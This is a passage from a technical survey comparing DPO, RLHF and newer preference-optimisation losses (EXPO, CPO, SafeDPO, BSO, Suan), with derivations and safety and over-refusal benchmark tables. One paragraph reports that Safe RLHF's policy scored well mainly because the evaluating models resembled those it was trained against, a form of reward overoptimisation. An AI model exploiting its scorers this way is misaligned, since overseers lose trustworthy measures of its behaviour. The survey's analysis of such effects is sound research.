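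Song and colleagues cite several experiments from 2024 in which online methods outperformed offline ones, including work by Tang and colleagues, who attribute the difference to sampling from the current policy. Huang and colleagues agree that online feedback reduces overoptimisation but point out that collecting it is costly and often impractical.

New labels correct mistakes only after the policy has started to make them, and their accuracy depends on the labeller. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels, its errors on unfamiliar responses affect training, as they do in RLHF. Online DPO also puts no limit on the total KL, and replacing the reference policy after each round loosens the penalty further. A developer could add HyPO's KL term to control drift while the new labels correct the rewards, but training would then have to generate responses throughout, which DPO was designed to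 avoid.

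## DPO and RLHF part when the policy is constrained (from mid-2024)

DPO and RLHF can differ even when the preference data cover every response. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues trace this difference to the model itself. DPO's derivation starts from the best of all possible policies, but training never searches all of them. A network of a given size can represent only some policies, weight decay favours those with small weights, and a run that stops after one epoch can reach only policies within a limited number of updates of its starting point. They call the remaining policies the constraint set. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise identifies DPO's key assumption as realizability, meaning that the model can represent the solution from which DPO is derived.

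Hu and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that the best policy in a constraint set can differ between DPO and RLHF, even when RLHF uses the true reward.

### Two directions of the same divergence

The proof uses a simple case in which every prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of ½, β = 1, and annotators sometimes disagree. The best unrestricted policy, π*, then gives each response as often as annotators prefer it.

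For RLHF, the first section showed that maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*).

For DPO, the reference probabilities cancel, and the loss on a labelled pair is

−log[π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l))] = −log π(y_w),

because the two probabilities sum to one. Response y wins a share π*(y) of the comparisons, so the average loss is

−Σ π*(y) log π(y) = KL(π*‖π) + constant.

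DPO therefore minimises the forward KL. Both divergences are zero only at π*, so the methods give the same policy whenever the constraint set contains π*, but may give different ones when it doesn't.

The proof doesn't give a constraint set for which the choices differ, and for some sets they don't. With a single prompt and two responses, a policy is one number, and both divergences grow as that number moves away from its ideal value. If the constraint set is an interval, both methods pick the end nearest the ideal. The theorem is therefore only that the solutions can differ.

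The contrast between forward and reverse KL also holds only in the simple case. With more responses or a different β, DPO minimises a forward KL between the annotators' label probabilities and those the policy implies for each pair. RLHF still minimises the reverse KL over whole responses.

### One probability for two prompts

Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common prompts, so it must give the first response, a refusal, with the same probability p on both. The ideal probability of refusing is 0.9 for one prompt, a dangerous request, and 0.5 for the other, which is ambiguous. The rest of the simple case stays the same.

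DPO's average loss is

−½[0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)] − ½[0.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p)] = −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)],

which is lowest at p = 0.70. RLHF works with rewards. The refusal's reward advantage is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so it averages 1.10, and the best shared probability is σ(1.10) = 0.75. In short, DPO averages the ideal probabilities, while RLHF averages the reward gaps.

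| Ideal probabilities of refusing | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.909 |
| 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2 (three prompts) | 0.463 | 0.647 |

Raising the first ideal from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only nine percentage points to the share of annotators who prefer refusal, but it more than doubles the reward gap, from 2.20 to 4.60, which is why RLHF's answer moves so much further than DPO's. In the last row, the methods favour opposite responses because a strong preference on one prompt outweighs two weaker ones under RLHF but not under DPO.

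RLHF's policy scores higher on the shared objective, which RLHF maximises, by 0.006 in the first row and 0.114 in the second, but DPO's policy is better at predicting annotators' choices. Neither standard is enough to decide which policy a developer should want. In the second row, RLHF lowers the rate of answering the dangerous request from 25.5% to 9.1%, but it also refuses the ambiguous request 91% of the time, although annotators are evenly split on it.

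The calculation assumes that RLHF has the true reward for each prompt. If the reward model couldn't distinguish the prompts either, it would fit a single reward gap to all the labels. Maximum likelihood would set that gap at 0.85, which predicts a 70% preference for refusal, and RLHF would then arrive at p = 0.70, as DPO does. In this example, the methods give different results only because the reward model can distinguish the prompts and the policy can't. A lack of capacity would often affect both networks, particularly if they are the same size. Early stopping need not affect both, because a developer can train the reward model for longer than the policy.

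### The weight-decay test

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial problem with one prompt and three responses. The true rewards came from ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reference policy gave the responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β was 0.1. The policy had one adjustable number per response. The researchers trained one policy with DPO and one with RLHF for 100 epochs, adding the same penalty, α‖π‖², to both losses, and repeated this for several values of α.

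Without the penalty, the two policies were almost identical, as the standard derivation predicts. The distance between them grew considerably as α increased. The paper calls the penalty weight decay, but its formula applies to the policy's probabilities rather than the network's weights. Either version would pull this policy towards giving all three responses equally often.

The test doesn't isolate the effect in Theorem 3. The theorem compares the two methods on the same constraint set, whereas a penalty with the same weight can restrict them by different amounts. For example, with a single prompt, two responses and an ideal probability of 0.9 for one of them, the methods agree when the probability is constrained to any interval. But if we add half the sum of the squared probabilities to each loss, DPO gives 0.804 and RLHF gives 0.825, because the losses rise at different rates away from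 their shared minimum. Some of the distance in the experiment could have come from this mismatch.

Early stopping raises a similar problem, because the policies that training can reach in a fixed number of updates depend on the loss. DPO and RLHF therefore face different constraint sets even if they start from the same model and stop after the same number of steps. This difference alone could lead them to produce different policies, even without any conflict between forward and reverse KL.

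The experiment confirms that constraining the policy can make DPO and RLHF reach different solutions in a toy problem where RLHF uses the true reward. It doesn't measure how much they differ in a language model. A large network can distinguish most prompts, which should reduce the effect of limited capacity, but developers still stop DPO early, which also constrains the policy.

### What this does to DPO's justification

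Hu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a common explanation of DPO's success, its connection to RLHF, is incomplete. With one label per pair, the exact minimum of the DPO loss ignores the reference policy, so developers rely on early stopping and similar restrictions to keep the model near that policy. But these restrictions also undermine the equivalence with RLHF. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should judge DPO by how its loss behaves under such restrictions.

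To show that the loss doesn't need that connection, they derive it again without a reward or a KL penalty:

1. For each pair, take the odds of the rejected response against the preferred one, raised to the power β/2, under both the policy and the reference policy.
2. Treat these two numbers as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance, which can differ between pairs.
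3. Choose the variance that makes the two numbers most likely.

Up to constants, the negative log-likelihood is then

log([π(y_l)/π(y_w)]^β + [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)]^β),

which differs from the DPO loss only by a term that training can't change. Hu and colleagues don't believe that preferences follow a normal distribution. They want to show that one loss can have several derivations, so a derivation is weak evidence for how the loss will perform.

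This form of the loss does show how the reference policy usefully affects the slope. The loss can be written as log(γ + u), where u comes from the policy's odds and γ from the reference policy's, so its slope with respect to u is 1/(γ + u). When the reference strongly favours the preferred response, γ is small and the slope is very steep near u = 0. When the reference favours the rejected response, γ is large and the slope is gentler and more even. Hu and colleagues compare this to methods in robust statistics that adapt the shape of a penalty to the amount of noise, with a poor reference policy corresponding to noisy data.

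Their next paper, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), omits the constraint theorem. It mentions the problem briefly and refers readers to *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). According to that paper's abstract, constraints may obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF. A workshop paper with a nearly identical abstract, *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, makes the stronger claim that DPO's central substitution no longer holds. The milder wording fits the proof better because the equivalence holds whenever the constraint set contains π*.

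### Prompts the reference policy already handles well

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* makes another criticism, which applies even to an unrestricted policy. A reference policy may be right on some prompts and wrong on others, and a developer would like training to change it only where it is wrong. In the theorem, a policy is right when it gives responses in proportion to annotators' preferences. If 80% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, the right policy gives that response 80% of the time.

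Suppose annotators are split 80 to 20 on each of two prompts. The reference policy gives the preferred response 80% of the time on the first prompt and 50% on the second. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by four on both. The second prompt moves from 50% to 80%, as intended, but the first moves from 80% to 94%.

The preservation theorem extends this to every loss that depends on the policy only through a difference

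μ(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − μ(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

where μ is an increasing function and the loss has no more than one valley. DPO, IPO and f-DPO all fit this description. For a given split among annotators, such a loss has the same ideal difference on every prompt, regardless of the reference policy. If the ideal difference is zero, training doesn't correct the bad prompt. If it isn't zero, training also changes the good one.

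The 2024 version of the theorem is false as stated, because it doesn't require the good and bad prompts to have the same split among annotators. If annotators are evenly divided on the good prompt and the reference policy gives each response half the time, DPO leaves the policy unchanged on that prompt while still correcting it on a bad prompt with a split of 80 to 20. The 2025 version fixes this by requiring at least one good prompt and one bad prompt with the same split.

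RLHF shares this flaw, if it is one. With the true reward and β = 1, it would also give the preferred response 94% of the time on the first prompt and 80% on the second. Both methods are designed to increase reward, but the theorem's benchmark is a policy that matches the proportions of annotators' preferences.

Matching those proportions is often a poor goal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Similarly, if 80% of annotators prefer that a model refuse a request, a policy that matches them complies with it 20% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend matching as a way to preserve variety. If people like two answers almost equally and dislike a third, a policy that only maximises reward always gives the slightly preferred answer, while a matching policy alternates between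 the two they like. This is a good argument for matching in creative writing or matters of taste, but a weak one when answers could cause harm.

### TYPO and EXPO

The replacement loss in the 2024 paper is TYPO, short for "tame your preference optimization". It adds two terms:

log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) + β KL(π_ref‖π).

The first term, averaged over the labelled pairs, is lowest when the policy matches the annotators' preference proportions. The second is a forward KL, which a developer can estimate from unlabelled responses sampled from the reference policy before training. If the reference policy already matches the annotators, it minimises both terms, so training leaves it unchanged.

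The 2025 paper keeps this loss under the name compositional EXPO and adds a version based on regression. Let p_π be the policy's probability of y_w divided by its total probability for the pair, and define p_ref in the same way. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the regression loss is

(p_π − [w p_ref + (1 − w)])².

The loss, averaged over annotators' labels, is lowest when p_π equals w p_ref plus (1 − w) times the share of annotators who prefer that response.

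Both losses keep the preferred response's probability at 0.80 on the first prompt above. On the second, they raise it from 0.50 to 0.74, with β = 0.25 in TYPO or w = 0.2 in the regression loss. If every label on the second prompt favoured the same response, both would stop at 0.90, whereas DPO would continue towards 1.

Hu and colleagues say that restrictions on the policy pose no problem for these losses, because their derivations never rely on an equivalence with RLHF. The derivations do hold under such restrictions, but the proof that TYPO preserves good behaviour doesn't carry over, because it treats each prompt separately and so again assumes an unrestricted policy. In the shared-probability example, the reference already behaves correctly on the ambiguous prompt by refusing half the time, yet TYPO with β = 0.25 moves the shared probability to 0.66. When the policy can't treat the prompts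 differently, any loss produces a compromise between them.

The two losses also control drift differently. TYPO's KL term covers all responses the reference policy produces, so it penalises a policy that moves probability to responses outside the preference data. The regression loss, like DPO's, depends only on the odds within each pair, so such a move doesn't affect it.

The regression loss may also work poorly on long responses. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds contains the factor p_π(1 − p_π), which is about 0.00005 when the policy favours the wrong response by 10 nats. Gaps that large are common between whole responses, so without a length correction the loss would barely change the reference policy's most confident mistakes.

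### How the replacement losses performed

Tests on artificial problems support the theory. As β approached zero, DPO, IPO and f-DPO gave only the most popular of three responses, while compositional EXPO matched annotators' proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a test with one good and one bad prompt, only EXPO preserved performance on the good prompt while improving it on the bad one across a wide range of weights. These tests measured distance from the matching policy, which only EXPO targets, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that EXPO gives better responses.

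The researchers also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the data, both versions of EXPO did better than DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO. The researchers sampled 25 responses per prompt to check variety.

| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.29 |
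| EXPO, compositional | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| EXPO, regression | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The gain in variety is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

Another experiment started from Llama-3-8B and used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
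|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| IPO | 11.16% | 13.31% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| EXPO, regression | 14.64% | 20.32% |

EXPO and DPO have the same raw win rate, so EXPO's advantage depends entirely on the correction for length. The DPO and IPO settings were the best ones from an earlier paper on SimPO, but they may not have been the best here because limited hardware forced a different batch size.

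None of the experiments on language models included RLHF or varied how tightly training restricted the policy, so they provide some evidence about EXPO as an alternative to DPO but none about Theorem 3. Hu and colleagues suggest that DPO's defects may explain part of RLHF's advantage in other studies, since those studies mostly compared RLHF with DPO and its close relatives. A direct comparison between EXPO and RLHF would test this.

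### A claimed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different reason for DPO and RLHF to part. For a pair in which most annotators prefer y_w, let

δ_π = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l).

δ_π is positive when the policy π is more likely to give the preferred response than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation relies on an unstated assumption that δ_π* > 0, meaning that the optimal RLHF policy π* is more likely to give the response annotators prefer.

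That isn't guaranteed. The solution to the shared objective satisfies

δ_π* = δ_ref + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β,

so if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the best policy still favours it. Their theorem says that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if δ_π* > 0 for every pair in the data.

A small example contradicts it. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. Then δ_ref = −2.20 and δ_π* = −1.20, so the condition fails. RLHF weights the responses by 0.1e and 0.9, which gives the preferred response a probability of 0.232. For DPO, annotators choose the preferred response 73% of the time, so the loss is lowest at h = 1, which gives δ_π = −1.20 and the same probability as RLHF.

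The two methods agree because DPO's substitution only rearranges the formula for δ_π* above, and that formula holds whether δ_π* is positive or negative. If annotators prefer y_w, the reward gap is positive, which requires δ_π* > δ_ref. Yang and colleagues correctly infer this, but then state the assumption as δ_π* > 0, which is a different condition.

In their theorem, Yang and colleagues also contrast RLHF, which converges to a definite δ_π*, with DPO, which they say keeps maximising the policy's advantage over the reference. But with Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss has its minimum at the same δ_π*. DPO goes beyond this value only when all the labels on a pair agree. In that case the policy eventually favours the preferred response, however wrong the reference policy was, so the minimum is no longer the outcome that worries them.

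The condition isn't sufficient for equivalence either. Suppose again that two prompts must share one probability, with ideal values of 0.9 and 0.6, and that the reference policy gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability. The best unrestricted policy favours the preferred response on both prompts, so the condition holds, but DPO and RLHF still produce different policies.

| Case | Is δ_π* > 0 for every pair? | DPO | RLHF |
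|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reference, unrestricted policy | No | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Even-handed reference, shared probability | Yes | 0.750 | 0.786 |

### A shared optimum that nobody wants

Yang and colleagues identify a real problem. In the first case, most annotators prefer one response, yet the trained policy gives the less preferred one 77% of the time. They acknowledge that RLHF produces the same ranking and describe that result as the best trade-off between reward and KL, a description that also applies to DPO. Their complaint is therefore about the objective both methods share, in which a strong KL penalty can preserve the reference policy's mistakes. Lowering β to 0.4 would raise the preferred response's probability to 0.575 under either method, but it would also weaken the penalty on all other drift from the reference policy.

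They also argue that DPO can get stuck before it corrects a wrong ranking, because its gradient weakens as δ_π rises from δ_ref towards zero. How much it weakens depends on β and the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −2.20, the pair's weight in the gradient, βσ(−βh), falls by only about a tenth by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. With δ_ref = −50, which is possible for long responses, it falls to about 1/75 of its starting value. DPO may then take a long time to correct the ranking, even if all the pair's labels agree. This difficulty in optimisation can leave a DPO policy short of an optimum that it shares with RLHF.

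### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that the best policy favours the responses annotators prefer. In the example with the poor reference policy, the constraint raises the preferred response's probability from 0.232 to at least 0.5. This increases the KL from 0.07 to 0.51 nats and lowers the objective from 0.16 to −0.01. CPO is designed to trade some of the shared objective for the correct ranking.

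A conservative version, E-CPOC, needs no reward model. It replaces βh in the logistic loss with βh − Ψ, where Ψ comes from the constraint, so the constraint acts as a margin. In the example, Ψ = 1.20 moves the minimum from h = 1 to h = 2.20, just enough to make the two responses equally likely. Yang and colleagues describe DPO in similar terms, as a ranking loss that pushes δ_π above δ_ref even when δ_ref is negative. CPO raises that target to at least zero.

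CPO reportedly achieves state-of-the-art performance on standard benchmarks. These results support CPO as a training method, but they can't show that the equivalence theorem holds, because a loss with a different optimum may suit the benchmarks better.

Yang and colleagues also prove that E-CPOC is equivalent to RLHF with explicit constraints. The proof requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a trained policy close to the best one the network can represent, and enough data. It also assumes approximate realizability, meaning the network can come within a small error of the target δ on every training pair. Hu and colleagues question this assumption. In the shared-probability example with ideal values of 0.9 and 0.5, the targets are 2.20 and 0, so any single value misses at least one target by 1.10 or more.

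The condition on data is also stricter than it looks. Yang and colleagues say that the error in the estimated preference rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. This holds if annotators label the same pairs repeatedly, but in a dataset with one label per pair, adding more pairs doesn't reduce the error for any individual pair.

Requiring a policy to prefer y_w over y_l is also awkward when the comparison is between whole responses. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a particular 100-token answer is 62 nats less likely than a particular 10-token answer because it is longer. A policy can give good long answers nearly all the time and still assign each of them a lower probability than one bad short answer, because it spreads its probability over so many good ones. Unless the comparison corrects for length, the constraint would force large changes to a policy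 that already behaves well.

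## Safety labels in place of a multiplier (from 2025)

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but settled for a limit on average cost, and C-DPO, SACPO and PD-DPO use the same weaker limit. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) returns to requiring that every response be safe, and shows that this stricter constraint makes the problem simpler because there is no multiplier to find. The method needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, only ordinary helpfulness comparisons and a label marking each response as safe or unsafe.

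### The best policy under a ban

Kim and colleagues replace the reward with one that equals r(y) for a safe response and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The usual solution then gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, and every safe response a probability of

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z now sums over safe responses only. The table adds this policy to the earlier results for the three-response example with β = 1.

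| | No limit | Expected cost at most 0.1 | Unsafe responses banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.100, 0.658, 0.242 | 0, 0.731, 0.269 |
| Average reward | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| KL from π_ref | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reward minus KL | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The last column is the first with A removed and the other probabilities scaled up. In principle, a developer could get the same policy by sampling from the unconstrained model until a safe response appears, which would take about three attempts here. If the unconstrained policy is safe with probability s, the ban lowers the objective by β log(1/s), or about 1.1 in the example.

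The theory assumes that on every prompt the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least some δ > 0. This is a mild assumption, since a model can always refuse. The proof treats the ban as the limit of a penalty C on unsafe responses. To keep the probability of an unsafe response below ε, it is enough to have

C ≥ r_max − r_min + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For ε = 0.001, the example needs C = 8.2 by this formula and 7.6 by direct calculation. If safe responses had a reference probability of only one in a million, the formula would still ask for no more than 23.

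### Swapping and discarding pairs

SafeDPO puts the ban into effect by editing the helpfulness data before training:

1. If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

It then minimises the DPO loss on the remaining data. In the example, swapping cuts A's chance of beating B from 0.73 to 0 and of beating C from 0.88 to 0, while B's chance of beating C stays at 0.73. Relabelling with a multiplier left A some chance of winning, which depended on the rewards, but swapping reduces it to 0 whatever the rewards are.

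Kim and colleagues state that the loss on the edited data equals the DPO loss for their modified reward. This is true for pairs with at least one safe response. If both responses are unsafe, the reward difference is −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined, so discarding the pair is a choice that doesn't follow from the formula.

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe loses nothing if other pairs compare those responses with safe ones. But if a prompt appears in only one pair, discarding the pair removes the prompt, and the model probably needs correction on prompts that drew two unsafe responses. According to the cost model in the experiments, the starting model answered 55% of test prompts unsafely. If responses in the training pairs were unsafe at the same rate, and the two responses in a pair were independent, this rule would discard about 30% of pairs.

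### A margin that leaves the optimum alone

For pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, SafeDPO also subtracts a safety margin Δ:

−log σ(βh − Δ).

Kim and colleagues add the margin to strengthen the signal, because swapping alone might suppress unsafe responses only gradually. They prove that the margin doesn't change the best policy, which already gives unsafe responses zero probability. Margins looked weak for the same reason when each pair had only one label.

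A language model cannot give a response zero probability, so the strength of the gradient during training is what matters. A pair's weight in the gradient is βσ(Δ − βh). The main experiments used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. Once training has made the unsafe response a million times less likely relative to the safe one (h = 13.8), the factor σ(Δ − βh) is 0.20 without the margin and 0.9998 with it. With the margin, the factor drops to one half only at h = 100. The margin therefore keeps the gradient weight close to its maximum on pairs that the policy has already learned.

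Safety stayed high for every Δ from 0 to 20, but Δ = 50 reduced helpfulness. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weight staying near its maximum, which makes the loss resemble the unweighted one that made models degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

The proof also requires that safety labels never conflict. Suppose annotators mark A as unsafe and B as safe in 90% of comparisons but do the reverse in 10%. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at h = 2.2 without a margin and at h = 12.1 with Δ = 10. The margin does change the optimum here, and makes training follow the majority label much more strongly, which helps if the majority is right.

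### Results against Safe RLHF and SACPO

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the reproduced Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF and then trained it on about 27,000 pairs from the same dataset. The table scales helpfulness so that the fine-tuned model scores 0 before training on the pairs, and DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 dangerous ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to these prompts.

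| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Dangerous XSTest prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred response | 9.08 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
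| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

The second row shows why SafeDPO swaps pairs. Deleting the pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe response instead left the model giving unsafe responses half the time. Adding a margin of 10 to that version raised the share of safe responses only to 62%. A margin helped DPO trained on harmlessness comparisons more, raising the share from 77% to 94%. The paper's conclusion that a margin can't replace swapping therefore holds better for some datasets than others.

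SafeDPO's perfect scores depend on the judge. GPT-4 flagged none of the 798 answers on the main test as unsafe, while the cost model flagged 25. On XSTest, zero failures in 200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

The choice of scorer matters even more for Safe RLHF. When Kim and colleagues switched to the first-round Beaver reward and cost models, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness with an average cost of −11.8, compared with 1.3 and −7.7 for SafeDPO. Those scorers closely resemble the models that Safe RLHF trains against, so the policy had in effect been trained to score well on them. The comparisons of PD-DPO with Beaver-v3 used the same first-round scorers and need the same caution. The scorers used for the table come from a later version of the Beaver project, so they are not fully independent either.

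GPT-4 also tends to mark harmful answers as unhelpful, so safer models gain on helpfulness as well as safety. To remove this effect, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only on prompts that both models had answered safely. It chose SafeDPO's answer over Safe RLHF's 60% of the time and over SACPO's 74% of the time.

Five human annotators rated 200 responses from each model and found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. The starting model got the highest helpfulness rating, 87%, because the annotators' instructions counted a direct answer to a harmful request as helpful.

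The baselines have weaknesses. SACPO and P-SACPO were existing public models, which may have had a different starting point. Safe RLHF ran with a batch size of only 8 because of memory limits, and its scores varied far more between seeds than SafeDPO's. The paper also tested MoCAN, but only with multipliers up to 2, where half of its responses were unsafe, so the test doesn't show how MoCAN performs under a strict limit. A cautious reading is that SafeDPO roughly matches Safe RLHF on safety and helpfulness but trains much faster, taking 23 minutes compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF and its reward and cost models.

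### BSO derives the margin

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic. They start from a finite penalty C on unsafe responses and write the best policy's odds for a pair as a product of three factors:

π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β) × e^(−C(s_w − s_l)/β).

Here p is the probability that annotators find y_w more helpful, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. With β = 1 and C = 5, the factors for A relative to B are 1, e and e⁻⁵. Their product is e⁻⁴, so A is about 0.018 times as likely as B.

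Rearranging the equation gives a target for training. Define

R = exp(−βh − C(s_w − s_l)).

The policy is optimal when R equals (1 − p)/p for every pair. To measure the mismatch, the method uses a Bregman divergence, which takes a convex function g and computes how far g at one point lies above its tangent drawn at another. Each choice of g leads to a loss,

g′(R)R − g(R) − g′(1/R),

that a developer can average over labelled pairs without knowing p. A logistic choice of g turns this into

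−log σ(βh + C(s_w − s_l)),

which is the cost-penalty margin from the earlier derivation, with C as the price.

Nguyen and colleagues call this formula "exactly the SafeDPO objective". The expression inside σ is the same, but their derivation uses the original helpfulness labels, while SafeDPO swaps them first. With the original labels and C = 5, the best policy gives A 1.3% of the time. With swapped labels, it never gives A, even when the margin is zero. The derivation therefore supports using a margin instead of a swap, but SafeDPO uses both.

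BSO does the same in practice. Large values of C made training unstable, so the method swaps and discards pairs as SafeDPO does and keeps a "moderate" C in the loss. The derivation does not cover this combination.

BSO's main difference from SafeDPO is its choice of g. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

¼[R^(1+κ)/(1 + κ) − R^(−κ)/κ],

where κ (λ in the paper) controls how much extra weight poorly separated pairs get. Apart from the factor β, a pair's weight in the gradient is (R^(1+κ) + R^(−κ))/4. SafeDPO's corresponding weight is R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1.

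The main runs used C = 30 and κ = 0.2. At the start of training, a pair of one safe and one unsafe response has R = e³⁰, which gives it a weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair with matching safety labels. BSO caps the size of each update, so training can still work, but by the formula one such pair would far outweigh all the helpfulness pairs in its batch until βh came close to 30. The weight also rises again as R approaches zero. If a pair has only one label, the loss has no lower bound, and the better the policy separates the pair, the more weight training eventually puts on separating it further. The paper's analysis covers only values of R near 1 and above.

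Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B with PKU-SafeRLHF. On both models, BSO was more helpful and produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, according to the Beaver project's scorers. DeepSeek-V4 also gave it the best scores on the Llama model. The researchers tried eight values of C and six of κ on the smaller model. Results got worse from C = 40 upwards, and both measures collapsed at κ = 0.6 and above, possibly because of the extreme weights.

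These experiments modestly support BSO. On the smaller model, BSO at its best setting was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. The paper doesn't describe any repeated runs or separate data for choosing C and κ. It also claims that BSO has one more hyperparameter than DPO, although the default method has both C and κ.

### Over-refusal and Suan

SafeDPO refused 12.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about four times as many as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the ban itself. But if every response to a prompt is safe, the ban removes nothing and leaves the best policy for that prompt unchanged. The refusals must arise because the network can't treat each prompt separately, so training on dangerous prompts also changes its answers to similar-looking harmless ones. A large margin Δ could make this worse, because training would keep widening the gap between safe and unsafe responses for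 longer. The XSTest results cover only one setting of Δ, so they can't isolate the margin's effect.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, try to reduce over-refusal by designing the gradient directly. They argue that training rarely reaches the minimum of a loss, so its slope along the way matters more. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

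where the sum covers both responses and cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. They use τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

The first term ignores the reference policy. Its τ has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's Δ, so training eases off sooner on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. When the two responses are equally likely, the pair's weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5.

The second term keeps each response near its own reference probability, which DPO doesn't do. The earlier policies P and Q had the same DPO loss, even though Q mostly gave an unseen response. Suan's first term can't separate them either, but the sum in its second term is 0.13 for P and 1.32 for Q. The effect would be smaller in a language model, as with C-3DPO's condition on each pair.

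Suan doesn't ban anything, because its loss has a finite minimum. If training can adjust the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe responses independently, which is roughly true of long responses, the loss is lowest when the safe response is about 13 times as likely as the unsafe one, assuming the reference policy gives them equal probability. The pull towards the reference is bounded, so the safe response ends up at least seven times as likely however strongly the reference favoured the unsafe one. IPO doesn't guarantee this. However, Suan compares whole-response probabilities, so a long safe answer starts at a disadvantage against a short harmful one.

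The researchers fine-tuned eight open base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows scores averaged across the eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful HarmBench prompts that drew an unsafe answer. OR-Bench is a second set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For AlpacaEval, a language model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

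| Method | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

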